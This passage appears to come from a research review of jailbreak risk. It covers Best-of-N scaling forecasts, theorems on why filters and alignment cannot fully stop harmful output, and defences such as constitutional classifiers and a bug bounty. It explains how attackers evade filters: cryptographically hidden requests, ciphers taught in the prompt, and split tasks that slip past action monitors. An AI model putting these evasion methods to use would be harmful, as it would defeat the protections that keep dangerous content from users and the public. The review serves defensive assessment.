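Extra attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. On GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that generates strings with a trained model did better than random text changes on the first attempt, but the random changes overtook it by the fifteenth. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had a success rate of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the other attack. An assessor who dropped the random changes after a single-attempt test would have missed the attack that works better for a persistent attacker.

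### Is there a fixed power law?

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the power law is an illusion. He ran Best-of-N attacks on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 requests from AdvBench, and measured the exponent at each value of N. Under a true power law, the exponent would settle to a constant value, but it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at hundreds of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the number of requests that still resist the attack by about a fifth if the exponent is 0.1, and by 99% if it is 2.

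Biroli instead uses a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a request's chance of success per attempt follows a bell curve. Extremely small chances are rarer under this distribution than under a Beta distribution, so fewer requests still fail after a very large number of attempts. He fitted the distribution to at most 100 altered versions of each request and predicted the share of requests that would still fail after 10,000. On two Qwen models, his predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from the Beta distribution were off by 1.7 on one and 1.9 on the other.

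His model made better predictions than the Beta model for requests he had left out of the fit. It has five parameters and the Beta model has two, which could explain a better fit but would not by itself explain better predictions for those requests. His model is also consistent with the earlier errors. If the exponent rises with N, a forecast that assumes a fixed exponent will be too low, as the forecasts of Hughes and colleagues were for the most vulnerable models.

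One reason for caution is that most of Biroli's experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider can't do to a private model, though he found the same pattern when he changed the text. His main judge was also poor. When people checked a sample of its verdicts on one model, only 14% of the answers it had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The results held up under the stricter judge, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than the success rates.

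Biroli also disputes a finding by Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. They report that a strong attack can change the curve from a power law to something much steeper:

share of requests that survive ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The first part, with the exponent ν, is the familiar power law. The second is an exponential decline, which eventually dominates if μ is above zero. In their theory, μ is above zero when the attack has some minimum chance of success on even the safest request. They saw the shift to exponential decline on Llama 3.2 3B but not on a stronger GPT model, and concluded that it depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

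According to Biroli, a small test set can produce the same change. An average over 400 requests is a sum of 400 exponential curves, and after enough attempts only the hardest request contributes noticeably. If each attempt at that request has a 1% chance of success, the surviving share after N attempts becomes 0.99^N / 400, which is exponential whatever the model or attack. To check this, he drew smaller random sets from his 400 requests. Each set followed the general curve until its hardest request dominated the average, and larger sets followed it for longer.

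This is good evidence about Biroli's data, and it is a reason to doubt any sudden steepening in a small test. It doesn't prove that Halder and colleagues saw the same effect, because a strong attack might really leave no request safe. Repeating their experiment with several thousand requests would help show which explanation is right, since a steepening caused by the size of the test set should then appear later.

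*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four kinds of attack by the computing power they use and fits a different curve, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. It can level off below 100%, meaning that attacks never succeed on some requests, whereas a power law implies that they eventually succeed on every request.

The curves may agree closely over the tested range and still diverge far beyond it. The best-supported forecasts go about ten times beyond the data, from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 or from 100 to 1,000. To forecast much further than that, an assessor should fit more than one curve and report the range of forecasts. Besides more attempts, it would help to test more requests, because the long-run forecast depends on the hardest requests and a small set contains few of them.

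### A defence that stops 99.8% of attempts

Developers often report the share of attacks that a defence stops. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that this share can be a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with two defences.

| Defence | Single attempts stopped | Successes in 10,000 attempts | Requests lost within 100 attempts |
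|---|---|---|---|
| The model checks each request itself | 99.8% | 23 | 12 |
| A separate classifier screens requests | 95.6% | 444 | 10 |

The classifier let through 444 successful attempts, about 19 times as many as the self-check's 23. But those 444 were concentrated on ten requests, while the 23 were spread over twelve. An attacker needs only one success per request, so the extra successes against the classifier added very little.

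The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the defences. When the researchers repeated a similar test of the self-check, the number of lost requests fell from 15 to 8, although the success rate of single attempts barely changed. With so few successes, the number of requests they fall on depends largely on luck. An assessor should therefore report the single-attempt rate and the number of requests lost at a stated budget, and repeat the test if successes are rare.

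Zhang and colleagues also tried to extend their results with a Beta model. They fitted it to the results of 100 attempts per request on three models that used the self-check, but it did not reproduce even those results.

| Model | Requests lost in the test | Beta model's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 9.3% |

The researchers think this happened because the requests fell into distinct groups. Attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests but only rarely for many others, and one Beta curve could not describe both groups. The researchers drew no conclusions about budgets above 100.

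This does not refute Feng and colleagues, because the two teams used the model differently. Zhang and colleagues added a separate group of requests on which attacks never succeed, and they fitted the curve by matching averages instead of finding the most likely parameters. Feng and colleagues' forecasting formula starts at the measured success rate, so it always matches that point, but its forecasts for larger numbers of attempts could still be wrong. Before trusting any such forecast, an assessor can fit the curve to part of the data, say the first 50 attempts at each request, and check whether it predicts the rest.

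### Forecasting rare answers among many users

Best-of-N forecasts are about one attacker who keeps trying. A developer may also want to know whether any of the next 100,000 prompts on a dangerous subject will get a forbidden answer when none of the first 1,000 did. Jones and colleagues developed a method for predicting this.

A model that refuses a prompt may still have had some chance of giving a harmful answer. That chance might be one in 10,000 for one prompt and one in a billion for another. An ordinary test counts both as refusals, but the first is much closer to failure. The forecast uses these hidden chances and has four steps.

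1. For each test prompt, measure the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer. The researchers mostly calculated this from the model's own token probabilities. Someone who could only sample answers would need about 10,000 of them to see a single one in 10,000 event.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads out the tiny values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, note what share of the test prompts scored at least as high. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and draw the best straight line through the ten points. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict rare floods, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line.
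4. Extend the line. To forecast the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts, find the score at which the line reaches a share of one in 100,000, and convert it back to a probability.

A simplified example with invented numbers uses two points instead of ten. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has at least a one in a million (10^(−6)) chance of getting the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one in 10,000 (10^(−4)) chance. A tenfold increase in prompts has then shrunk the exponent by a third. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third.

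| Number of prompts | Chance for the most dangerous prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing. According to the forecast, once a million prompts have been tried, someone is likely to have found a prompt that works about once in every 15 tries.

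The total risk is greater than that of the most dangerous prompt, because many small chances add up. If prompt i has probability p_i and each user asks once, the chance that at least one gets the harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

Jones and colleagues found that this can be high even when no single prompt is likely to succeed.

The method was tested on prompts written by a language model, 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts made from 100, 500 or 1,000 of these prompts were compared with what happened among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both that had received only pretraining.

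The forecast for the most dangerous prompt was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, this rose to 86%. The average error over all the settings was a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very wrong. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than only the ten highest.

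A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can be good enough for some decisions. If a developer would act on any chance above one in a million, a forecast of one in 1,000 leads to the same decision as the true chance of one in 10,000. Forecasts with errors that large are much less useful for deciding between two models with similar forecasts.

In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a key term anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed more than half the time. This test comes closer to measuring what a developer wants to know, although an answer can contain a key term and still be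 wrong or useless.

The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than their tests. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only a little more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and a line drawn through ten points would have to stay straight over that whole range.

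### Methods missing from the sample

All these forecasts assume that future attempts will resemble the tested ones. Feng and colleagues say that their fitted α and β describe one combination of attack, model, judge and requests, and may change if any of these does. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and do not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies.

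The assumption can fail badly when an attacker adds one known technique. Using random text changes alone, Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They needed only 274 to reach the same rate when they combined the changes with many-shot prompting. A forecast fitted to the text changes alone could have been accurate for that method and still have overstated the number of attempts an attacker needed by a factor of more than 20.

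An entirely new method is a worse problem, because the sample contains no attempts with it. A fitted curve describes how the chance of success varies among the prompts in the sample. A new method has its own distribution of chances, which cannot be learned from more attempts with the old methods. For example, no curve fitted to the results of the published encodings could have predicted how far codes taught in the prompt would outperform them.

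Even rare use of an untested method can add more successful attacks than all the tested methods produce. Suppose the tested methods succeed once in 100,000 attempts, and the assessor correctly forecasts ten successes in a million. If one attempt in 1,000 uses a new method that works half the time, it will add 500 successes. The forecast for the tested methods would still be right, but the total would be 51 times that forecast.

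Confidence intervals don't cover this error. They show how much the result might change with another sample of the same kind, so a very large test of familiar attacks can give a narrow interval around a figure that is far too low. An assessor can get some idea of how large the error might be by holding out one family of attacks, forecasting from the others, and seeing how far the held-out family exceeds the forecast. But even the held-out family is one that somebody has already thought of. Jones and colleagues suggest continually updating forecasts from real use, which would account for a new method only after people had begun to use it.

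## What can be guaranteed for every possible prompt

A forecast from test results covers only prompts like those in the test. To promise that a model will never give a certain kind of answer, a developer would need an argument that holds for every prompt, including those that use methods nobody has thought of yet. Since 2023, researchers have proved several theorems that limit such promises. Each theorem makes assumptions about the model, the filter or the attacker, and applies to a deployed model only as far as those assumptions hold.

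### Behaviour that keeps some probability

Safety training makes forbidden answers rare but seldom makes them impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain conditions, a suitable prompt can make such behaviour likely again. They describe the model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

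P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good.

The weight α is the bad component's share before the model has read anything, and safety training can make it tiny. A prompt changes the weights. If its sentences are much more typical of the bad component, the model's continuation shifts towards that component, just as a reader grows surer of who wrote an unsigned text with every characteristic sentence. Each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by about e^β or more, where β measures how different the two components are. Repeated multiplication eventually overcomes any α above zero. A prompt of this length, counted in sentences, is enough:

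length = (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β.

Here ε sets how closely the model's behaviour must match that of the bad component. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log(1/α) is 18, α is about one in 66 million. For that α, with β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences would be enough. Making α a million times smaller would add fewer than three sentences.

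Other precautions also lengthen the prompt an attack needs, but they don't rule the attack out. An operator's instruction to behave well increases the required length in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the attacker has to write more to outweigh the model's well-behaved replies. Generating n answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds just log(n)/β sentences, which is about 1.4 for a thousand answers in the example above.

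To test the theory, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to write disagreeable statements and used its text as the prompt. The ordinary chat model began to behave like the copy after roughly three sentences. But they tested attitudes such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from instructions for a weapon. The theorem also requires that, after every possible prompt, the bad component stays bad and remains distinguishable from the good one. A model that reliably recovered its good behaviour partway through a bad text would not meet these conditions. The theorem does not cover filters outside the model.

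Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call alignment support-preserving if it can make answers less likely but never impossible. They argue that such training, even combined with filters that have a limited computing budget, may never bring the probability of harm to zero. In a narrow sense this is almost true by construction, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. But the argument applies equally whether the probability of harm is one in ten or one in a trillion trillion.

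Their experiments measured how often a range of models gave harmful answers when protected by several kinds of filter. As they gave the filters more queries, the rate fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. However, they identified harmful answers by keywords, which can count a refusal as harmful if it names the danger, so the remaining rate may partly reflect scoring errors.

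*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) proves a statistical theorem. It splits a prompt into a concept, such as how to build a bomb, and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker may change only the query. For a given concept, the model's probabilities for all n possible answers form a point in a space with many dimensions. The model counts as jailbroken if this point lies in a harmful zone, where harmful answers have a combined probability above some small threshold. The paper assumes that harmful answers remain possible after safety training and that the attacker can move the point up to a distance ε towards the harmful zone.

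The proof uses a peculiarity of high-dimensional spaces: a thin margin around a zone of moderate size can cover nearly everything else. The chance that the attacker succeeds is at least

1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))).

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, and a reflects the size of the harmful zone. The factor γ measures how densely safety training packs models into the region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with an even spread. With the invented values a = −3, γ = 1 and a million possible answers, an attacker who can't move the point succeeds at least 0.1% of the time, and one who can move it by 0.005 succeeds at least 98% of the time.

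With γ = 50, though, the same formula gives a number below zero, which guarantees nothing. In a space with a million dimensions, good safety training could make γ far larger than 50, so the theorem is weakest for well-trained models. Its "chance" also refers to the range of models that training might have produced, so it isn't the success rate of attempts on one model. Su and colleagues also found a change in training that cut the average success rate of attacks on HarmBench requests from 42% to 37%.

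### Policies that no program can decide

A developer might accept that the model can produce forbidden answers and rely on a filter to catch them all. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a filter can't do this if it has to judge what an output means or does. Its first argument concerns outputs that are computer programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious.

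No filter can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless. A program might, for example, run a long calculation and do damage only if the calculation finishes. A filter that always classified such programs correctly could be used to determine which calculations finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that in every case.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, turned this into a general condition. A policy is a fixed set of forbidden outputs, and it is decidable if some algorithm can always determine whether an output belongs to it. If a model can produce every finite text, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is decidable, the filter can run the algorithm. Conversely, if such a filter exists, an algorithm can decide whether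 any text is forbidden by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it, then checking whether the filter blocks that output.

If a policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted outputs. These mistakes can still be a negligible share of the outputs people receive. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as we like. It passes a large finite set of permitted texts and blocks everything else. Undecidability therefore sets no minimum error rate, although nobody has a general method for building such a filter.

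Real models have a maximum output length, so the number of forbidden outputs is finite and a perfect filter exists in principle, if only as an enormous list. Glukhov and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code to its answer, that the user may know how to undo it, and that an encoded forbidden text is still forbidden. For every output, some code turns a forbidden text into that output, so a filter that forbids any text must forbid them all. The filter must therefore either allow everything or block everything.

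The two papers are compatible because they define forbidden text differently. Amer and colleagues treat a text as forbidden or not regardless of who reads it, while Glukhov and colleagues make this depend on what the reader can decode. By the second definition, even a shopping list is suspect, because someone might have a key that decodes it into a recipe for poison. In practice, the user usually has to explain the code to the model, and a filter that checks both the prompt and the answer can look for that explanation. Still, bijection learning, in which the user teaches the model a new code in the prompt, is a real example of what the theorem describes.

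### Filters weaker than the model

Operators want filters to be cheap, so a filter usually does much less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to show how an attacker could exploit this difference. Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long calculation. The best-known version starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes:

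solution = r^(2^t) mod n.

Someone who doesn't know the primes apparently has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. Knowing the primes allows a shortcut. For example, take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 5 × 11 = 55. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024. Anyone who knows the primes can divide 1,024 by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 and use the remainder, 24, as the exponent instead. Both methods give 16 modulo 55. In practice, t can be in the billions and the shortcut is still quick.

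The attack then has four steps.

1. The attacker encrypts a forbidden request so that the solution to a puzzle is the key.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. The attacker uses these digits, instead of genuine chance, to pick each next word in a program that writes innocent prompts. The result is an innocent-looking prompt.
3. The model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
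4. The filter would have to solve the same puzzle to notice anything, and it has too little time.

Ball and colleagues proved variants under other assumptions. In the table, "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

| What the filter checks | Condition | Filters that fail | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The model solves hidden puzzles | Filters much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
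| Prompts | The model and attacker share a secret key | All efficient filters | One-way functions exist |
| Prompts | The model has a public key | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption exists |
| Answers | The harm emerges only after the answer is used | All efficient filters, even ones stronger than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

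The researchers built their model to search its prompts for hidden puzzles, which no ordinary chat model does, and they acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, and give the example of a flaw in Ethereum contracts that cost more than $60 million in 2016. Their theorem disproves the claim that a filter that needs little computation could make every model safe without access to its internals. It doesn't show that the filter on a particular product will fail. An operator who doesn't trust the model's developer has more reason to worry, because a developer could build a model like this on purpose.

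### The refuted hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of computer science's standard hardness assumptions. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, summarises the hypothesis as the claim that finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula takes exponential time in the worst case.

The refutation doesn't affect any of the theorems above. Wolf and colleagues and Su and colleagues assume nothing about how hard a computation is, and undecidable problems stay undecidable however fast algorithms become. Only the theorems of Ball and colleagues, and the arguments that Dutt and colleagues borrow from them, depend on unproven hardness. They require only that certain problems have no efficient algorithm, as the table defines efficient, and the new algorithm is faster than exponential but doesn't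 meet that definition. Factoring n would break the main puzzle, and mathematicians could already factor in less than exponential time, so the puzzle never depended on exponential hardness.

The effect is even smaller in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility for any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer. Quantum computers are a more serious threat to these puzzles because they could factor n. Ball and colleagues point to newer puzzles, based on a problem called learning with errors, that may resist quantum attacks.

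### Rewriting prompts before the model reads them

A defence can rewrite a dangerous prompt into a safe one instead of blocking it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved that such a defence can't simultaneously be continuous (similar prompts lead to similar rewrites), leave safe prompts unchanged, and be complete (every rewritten prompt is safe).

To see the core of the proof, suppose each prompt has a risk score from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.5 are safe. The defence leaves safe prompts unchanged, including those that score 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999. If the defence is continuous, it must also leave a prompt that scores 0.5 unchanged, even though that score is not below the threshold. The general proof needs only a continuous score and a space of prompts without gaps. A single prompt exactly at the threshold may be harmless, but the researchers also show that a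 whole region stays unsafe if the risk rises more steeply than the defence can reduce it.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so the remaining doubt is whether their assumptions fit language models. Text is discrete, since no prompt lies between two that differ by a single token, and the paper gives a two-point space as an example where a defence can have all three properties. Bhatt and colleagues reply, correctly, that one can always draw a continuous curve through a finite set of measured scores, but the point where the curve crosses the threshold needn't correspond to any text that someone could send.

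In the version proved for finite sets, a complete defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Ordinary refusals do something similar by giving many forbidden requests the same reply, and little of value is lost. The operator only has to record the attack before the defence rewrites it.

Their experiment shows how much the theorem depends on continuity. They arranged prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid by how indirectly each one asked and how much authority it claimed, then scored them, and 66 of the 82 filled squares were unsafe. A simulated defence that could jump up to eight squares left none unsafe. The researchers say their theorem doesn't cover classifiers that reject prompts, filters on answers, safety training or human review, which together make up most of the protection around deployed models.

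### Whether a prompt exists and what it costs to find

Most of these theorems show that a bad prompt or an undetected output must exist, but not how hard it is to find. A bank vault is useful even though some combination opens it. If only one string of 20 tokens worked and nothing guided the search, no attacker would find it in practice. Attackers can find optimised strings because they can use a model's weights to guide the search.

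Wolf and colleagues come closest to showing how much work an attack takes, because their proof includes a method for building the prompt from text the bad component produces. But nobody can extract that component from a model, so they trained a copy of the model to imitate it. An attacker who can retrain a model doesn't need a jailbreak, because they could train away its refusals. With a private model, the attacker has to guess what the bad component would write, and the formula for the prompt's length doesn't give the number of guesses needed.

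Amer and colleagues give a simple bound that shows what is missing:

expected loss per use ≥ share of uses by attackers × chance that an attacker succeeds × loss from a success.

If one use in 10,000 is an attack, one attack in 1,000 succeeds, and a success costs at least $10 million, the expected loss is at least $1 per use. The theorems can rule out a success chance of zero, but finding out whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in a billion requires measurement, such as forecasting from repeated attempts or timing how long experts take to find a jailbreak.

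If a supplier claims that no prompt can make a general-purpose chatbot produce forbidden content, a customer can reasonably ask which assumption of the existence theorems does not hold for the product.

### What can be certified

Some guarantees hold for every prompt in a defined class. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a defence with such a guarantee against attacks that add tokens to a plain request, as the optimised strings do. The defence deletes tokens from the incoming prompt in every way the guarantee covers, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original request without the attacker's additions, so the defence rejects the prompt if the filter would have flagged that request on its own.

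The number of checks required depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table shows this number for a prompt of 100 tokens, up to 20 of which the attacker may have added.

| Where the added tokens may be | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10^20 |

Extra checks also increase over-refusal, because a harmless prompt must pass all of them. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure would probably be lower, because the shortened versions are so similar.

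If the filter catches 95% of plain forbidden requests, the guarantee covers only those 95%. It doesn't extend to translation, role-play or ciphers because, for example, deleting tokens from a request in isiZulu never produces the English original. A limit on prompt length could also provide a guarantee, and Wolf and colleagues mention it as a theoretical safeguard. By their estimates, though, the limit would have to be a few sentences, and no operator could sell a model limited to such short prompts.

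An operator can guarantee more by restricting the model's output. A filter can enforce a list of banned phrases perfectly, as Amer and colleagues note, but an answer that avoids the phrases can carry the same meaning. Glukhov and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which the model may return only answers that someone has approved in advance. If a bank limited its chatbot to 500 such answers, no prompt could make it write anything else, but it couldn't help a customer whose question those answers don't cover. In theory, even this chatbot could leak a forbidden text. Each choice among 500 answers carries about nine bits of information, so a model that followed a secret code could spell out the text over hundreds of replies.

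For agents, the most useful guarantees concern actions. Amer and colleagues prove that no filter can always determine from a program's text whether the program will perform a harmful action. They also prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. An email assistant without permission to send messages can't leak a file by email, whatever instructions somebody has hidden in the inbox, but the user then has to send every reply by hand. Letting the assistant send messages only to approved recipients is more convenient, but it could still leak the file to anyone on the list.

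This kind of guarantee doesn't help when the text itself is harmful. If the forbidden action is delivering dangerous instructions to a reader, the monitor has to judge the meaning of the text, and the earlier limits apply. The monitor can also miss split tasks like those of Kothamasu and colleagues, in which each step may be a permitted action.

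## Choosing defences against methods not yet seen

Guarantees cover only narrow classes of prompts and actions, so anyone operating a general-purpose model also needs defences that will probably hold against methods nobody has tried. A good way to compare defences is by how much their protection depends on having seen the prompting method. Most fall somewhere between a list of banned jailbreak phrases, which depends on it completely, and a limit on which tools an agent may use, which doesn't depend on it at all.

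### Training and filtering against known methods

The most direct response to a jailbreak is to add examples of it to the model's safety training. This can stop the method and close variants of it, as past-tense examples did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but very different methods may still work. In early experiments for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that training a model on successful attacks did not reliably protect it in new settings, such as when attackers moved from ordinary text to code. Training on recombined attack skills, as Dabas and colleagues did, seems to carry over better. If a trained refusal fails and there is no other safeguard, the attacker gets the answer without any warning to the operator.

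Refusal training is still improving. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these overall rates don't separate familiar methods from new ones, so an operator can't tell how much of the gain would carry over to a method the tests didn't include.

An input filter blocks forbidden requests written in plain words or in a disguise it has learned to recognise. It fails if the prompt doesn't reveal its purpose or is in a language or code that the model can interpret but the filter can't.

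Developers can add a filter quickly after somebody reports a jailbreak. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases. That technique had led the US government to impose export controls on the model. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks methods not yet seen.

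A filter depends less on known examples if it bans a whole class of behaviour. Sharma and colleagues' input classifier blocks any attempt to teach the model a code, whatever the message contains, and is instructed to treat completely unintelligible text as harmful. Such a rule covers codes that nobody has invented yet, including the random ones used in bijection learning, but it also blocks people who want to use a cipher for fun.

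### Reading the answer

An attacker can ask for the same dangerous instructions in thousands of ways, but a useful answer has to contain much the same information each time. A classifier that checks the answer can therefore ignore most of the variety in prompts, such as whether the user asked in verse, in the past tense or after 200 fake examples, as long as the answer is recognisable.

Sharma and colleagues found some evidence for this. Their output classifiers did better on jailbreaks that used unfamiliar transformations than on those that used familiar ones. The researchers point out that these classifiers read only the model's answers, which may not have been new to them even though the prompts were. They also suspect that the unfamiliar jailbreaks made the model's answers worse, and that strange answers are easier to flag.

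The attacker can still vary the answer, for example by getting the model to write it in code, replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, or give only a fragment. The classifier also detects only the subjects its developers trained it to detect, so one trained on chemical weapons information will let through a plan for a bank robbery.

### How rules become training data

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after their "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include school chemistry and the properties of household products. Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into a classifier in four steps.

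1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software creates many versions of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it, putting it into known jailbreaks and combining these changes.
3. The researchers add harmless requests and answers written by contractors, so that the classifier also sees ordinary use.
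4. They train one language model to judge prompts and another to judge answers.

The developers can cover a new subject by editing the rules and generating new data, without waiting for examples from real attackers. Step 2 relies on known methods, but the classifier is trained on the same forbidden content in many forms, which should teach it to recognise the content itself. In the researchers' experiments, adding more kinds of transformation generally improved detection.

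The permitted categories matter for security as well as convenience. A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it blocks. If harmless chemistry questions score high, the developer has to raise the threshold to let them through, and some attacks get through too. Examples of permitted content help the classifier separate harmless questions from attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that including these examples improved detection of attacks by more than 40% at a fixed rate of false alarms.

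The output classifier updates its score after every token and stops the answer once the score crosses the threshold, but the answer can still reveal something before then. In a simulation with about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the classifier stopped the answer too late in 117 cases.

### Paying people to break the classifiers

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, to find a universal jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had succeeded.

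The researchers used a model that did not refuse requests to produce reference answers, turned these into marking schemes, and had another model mark the participants' answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half the reference answers' average score. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the reference answers, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. One report initially appeared to succeed on all ten, but this was due to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had signalled a stop.

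Many of the best results exploited the way answers were marked. Participants reworded questions until they looked harmless, or got very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues believe such answers scored much higher than their usefulness warranted. That is plausible, though Anthropic was marking attacks on its own product.

The researchers also reran a random sample of the participants' prompts with parts of the defence removed. A model with no refusal training or classifiers gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, a low figure because participants had changed the questions so much. The rate fell to 14% with refusal training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers added.

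To estimate what this means for a real weapons project, the researchers imagined a process with 50 steps. A user of an unprotected model has a 95% chance of completing each step. An attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the others, which lowers the average chance per step to 77%. The chance of completing all 50 is then

0.95^50 = 7.7% without classifiers and 0.77^50 = 0.0002% with them.

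This is a reduction by a factor of about 36,000, and the researchers' own simulation gives a median factor of about 100,000. The result depends heavily on the assumption that one failed step ends the project. If both people had three independent tries at every step, their chances of success would be 99% and 54%, which differ by a factor of less than two. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and say that real projects allow some recovery from mistakes.

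### The cost in refused requests

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons and used more examples of permitted content. On 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

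The researchers used automated attacks to test the version that refused fewer requests. These included 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the training data. The model resisted more than 95% of those attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. This is encouraging evidence of protection against unseen methods. But the researchers had set the blocking thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, which included these attempts, so the result may slightly overstate the protection. And nobody in the 2025 study's bounty attacked this version. Participants spent thousands of hours attacking the other one, which refused too many requests to be usable.

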